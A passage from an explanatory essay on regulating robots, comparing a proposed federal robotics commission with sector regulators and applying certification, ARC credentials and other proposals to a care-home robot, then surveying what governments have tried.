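All of these approaches need officials who understand robots, and governments have few such officials. In *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, published by the Brookings Institution in 2014, Calo proposed a small body of engineers and lawyers. It would mainly advise other agencies on driverless cars, drones or surgical robots, and would also support legislators and courts. When American officials investigated reports that Toyota cars were accelerating by themselves, they had to ask NASA's engineers to examine the electronics. Calo thought the government should have such expertise permanently available.

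Vermeer and colleagues also want dedicated institutions. They cite as imperfect precedents the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and other bodies that made flying safer. The FAA example could even support the opposite conclusion, because the agency oversees one industry rather than a technology that many industries use.

The best argument for leaving regulation to sector regulators is that they understand the setting. A care inspector knows how to move a frail person from a bed to a chair, can enter the building, and can judge whether removing the robot would leave residents worse off. A robotics commission would know more about the technology than about the residents. California's vehicle regulator restricted Waymo's cars without needing a general robot agency. Perlo and colleagues want robot-specific certification, but they also think existing industry regulators may be the best places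 to direct some safety research.

But a care inspectorate, like other inspectorates, probably can't afford to hire experts in language models. It could also miss a fault that had already appeared in hospitals or hotels. Calo's version of the commission would avoid much of this conflict by advising the agencies and leaving most decisions to them. The law would still have to specify who can order a robot out of use when the engineers and the care inspector disagree.

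### The proposals in one care home

The table applies the proposals to the care-home robot. Some entries extend them to details that their authors did not discuss.

| Proposal | Before sale | In use | At withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification for a stated job | Tests for named tasks and rooms | Event recorder, audits, no uncertified tasks | Officials cancel the certificate and trace the robot by its broadcast identity |
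| Specialised robots | Weaker grip, fewer features, a narrower model | Updates by wire; wireless control only by authorised people | The home loses one function, because other machines do the rest |
| Responsibility follows control | Companies record versions and settings | Reports on tasks and hours; automatic reviews | Records show which homes run the faulty version, but nobody gains a new power to stop it |
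| Classes by social role | An assessment of its likely social role | Duties of care; reassessment after major updates | The maker has to avoid an abrupt end to the service |
| ARC | Tests of the model and the whole robot | A grant for each task; live supervision of lifting | Automatic suspension of one task, or revocation after harm |
| China's planned standards | Physical, data and ethical requirements | Constant identification, confirmation of intimate contact, emotional switch | The identity code helps to trace it; recyclers destroy its data |

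These proposals would affect the resident who hints at suicide and asks for her whole bottle of pills very differently. Under ARC, the robot would need a specific grant to handle medicines and would be tested on whether it refuses such requests. Certification would also help if handling medicines were outside the robot's stated job. A specialised tray carrier might not be able to pick up the bottle. Liu's reports would reveal the event only afterwards, if at all. Duties of care could support a lawsuit, but Ning and Ding don't specify how the robot should respond. China's planned limits on emotional dependence address a different danger.

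### What governments have already tried

Of these proposals, certifying a system for use in a specified place has the longest track record. California issues permits for driverless cars and can limit the types of road they use. South Korea has certified delivery and patrol robots for use on pavements since November 2023. These machines do narrow jobs, and no government appears to have applied the full scheme proposed by Perlo and colleagues to a general-purpose robot.

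Factories already limit the speed and force of robots that work beside people, and the United States requires drones to broadcast their identity. RAND's broader proposal to ban risky combinations of abilities has not been put into practice for civilian robots.

Governments have tried only parts of Liu's system. In the United States, large employers generally have to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, and since 2021 companies have had to report certain crashes involving automated cars to the federal government. Neither rule would require a report when a robot gradually takes over a carer's night rounds. Liu's task-level reports, automatic reviews and adjustment funds are still proposals.

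Ning and Ding's classes and the ARC credentials are still only proposals. Ning and Ding suggest trying their classes in the EU's regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new products under official supervision. Companion robots in elder care would be among the first cases. Eide and Holt hope to adjust their thresholds with data from ROBOWELL, a research programme on robots in Nordic care homes that runs until 2029. Congress has not created the robotics commission that Calo proposed.
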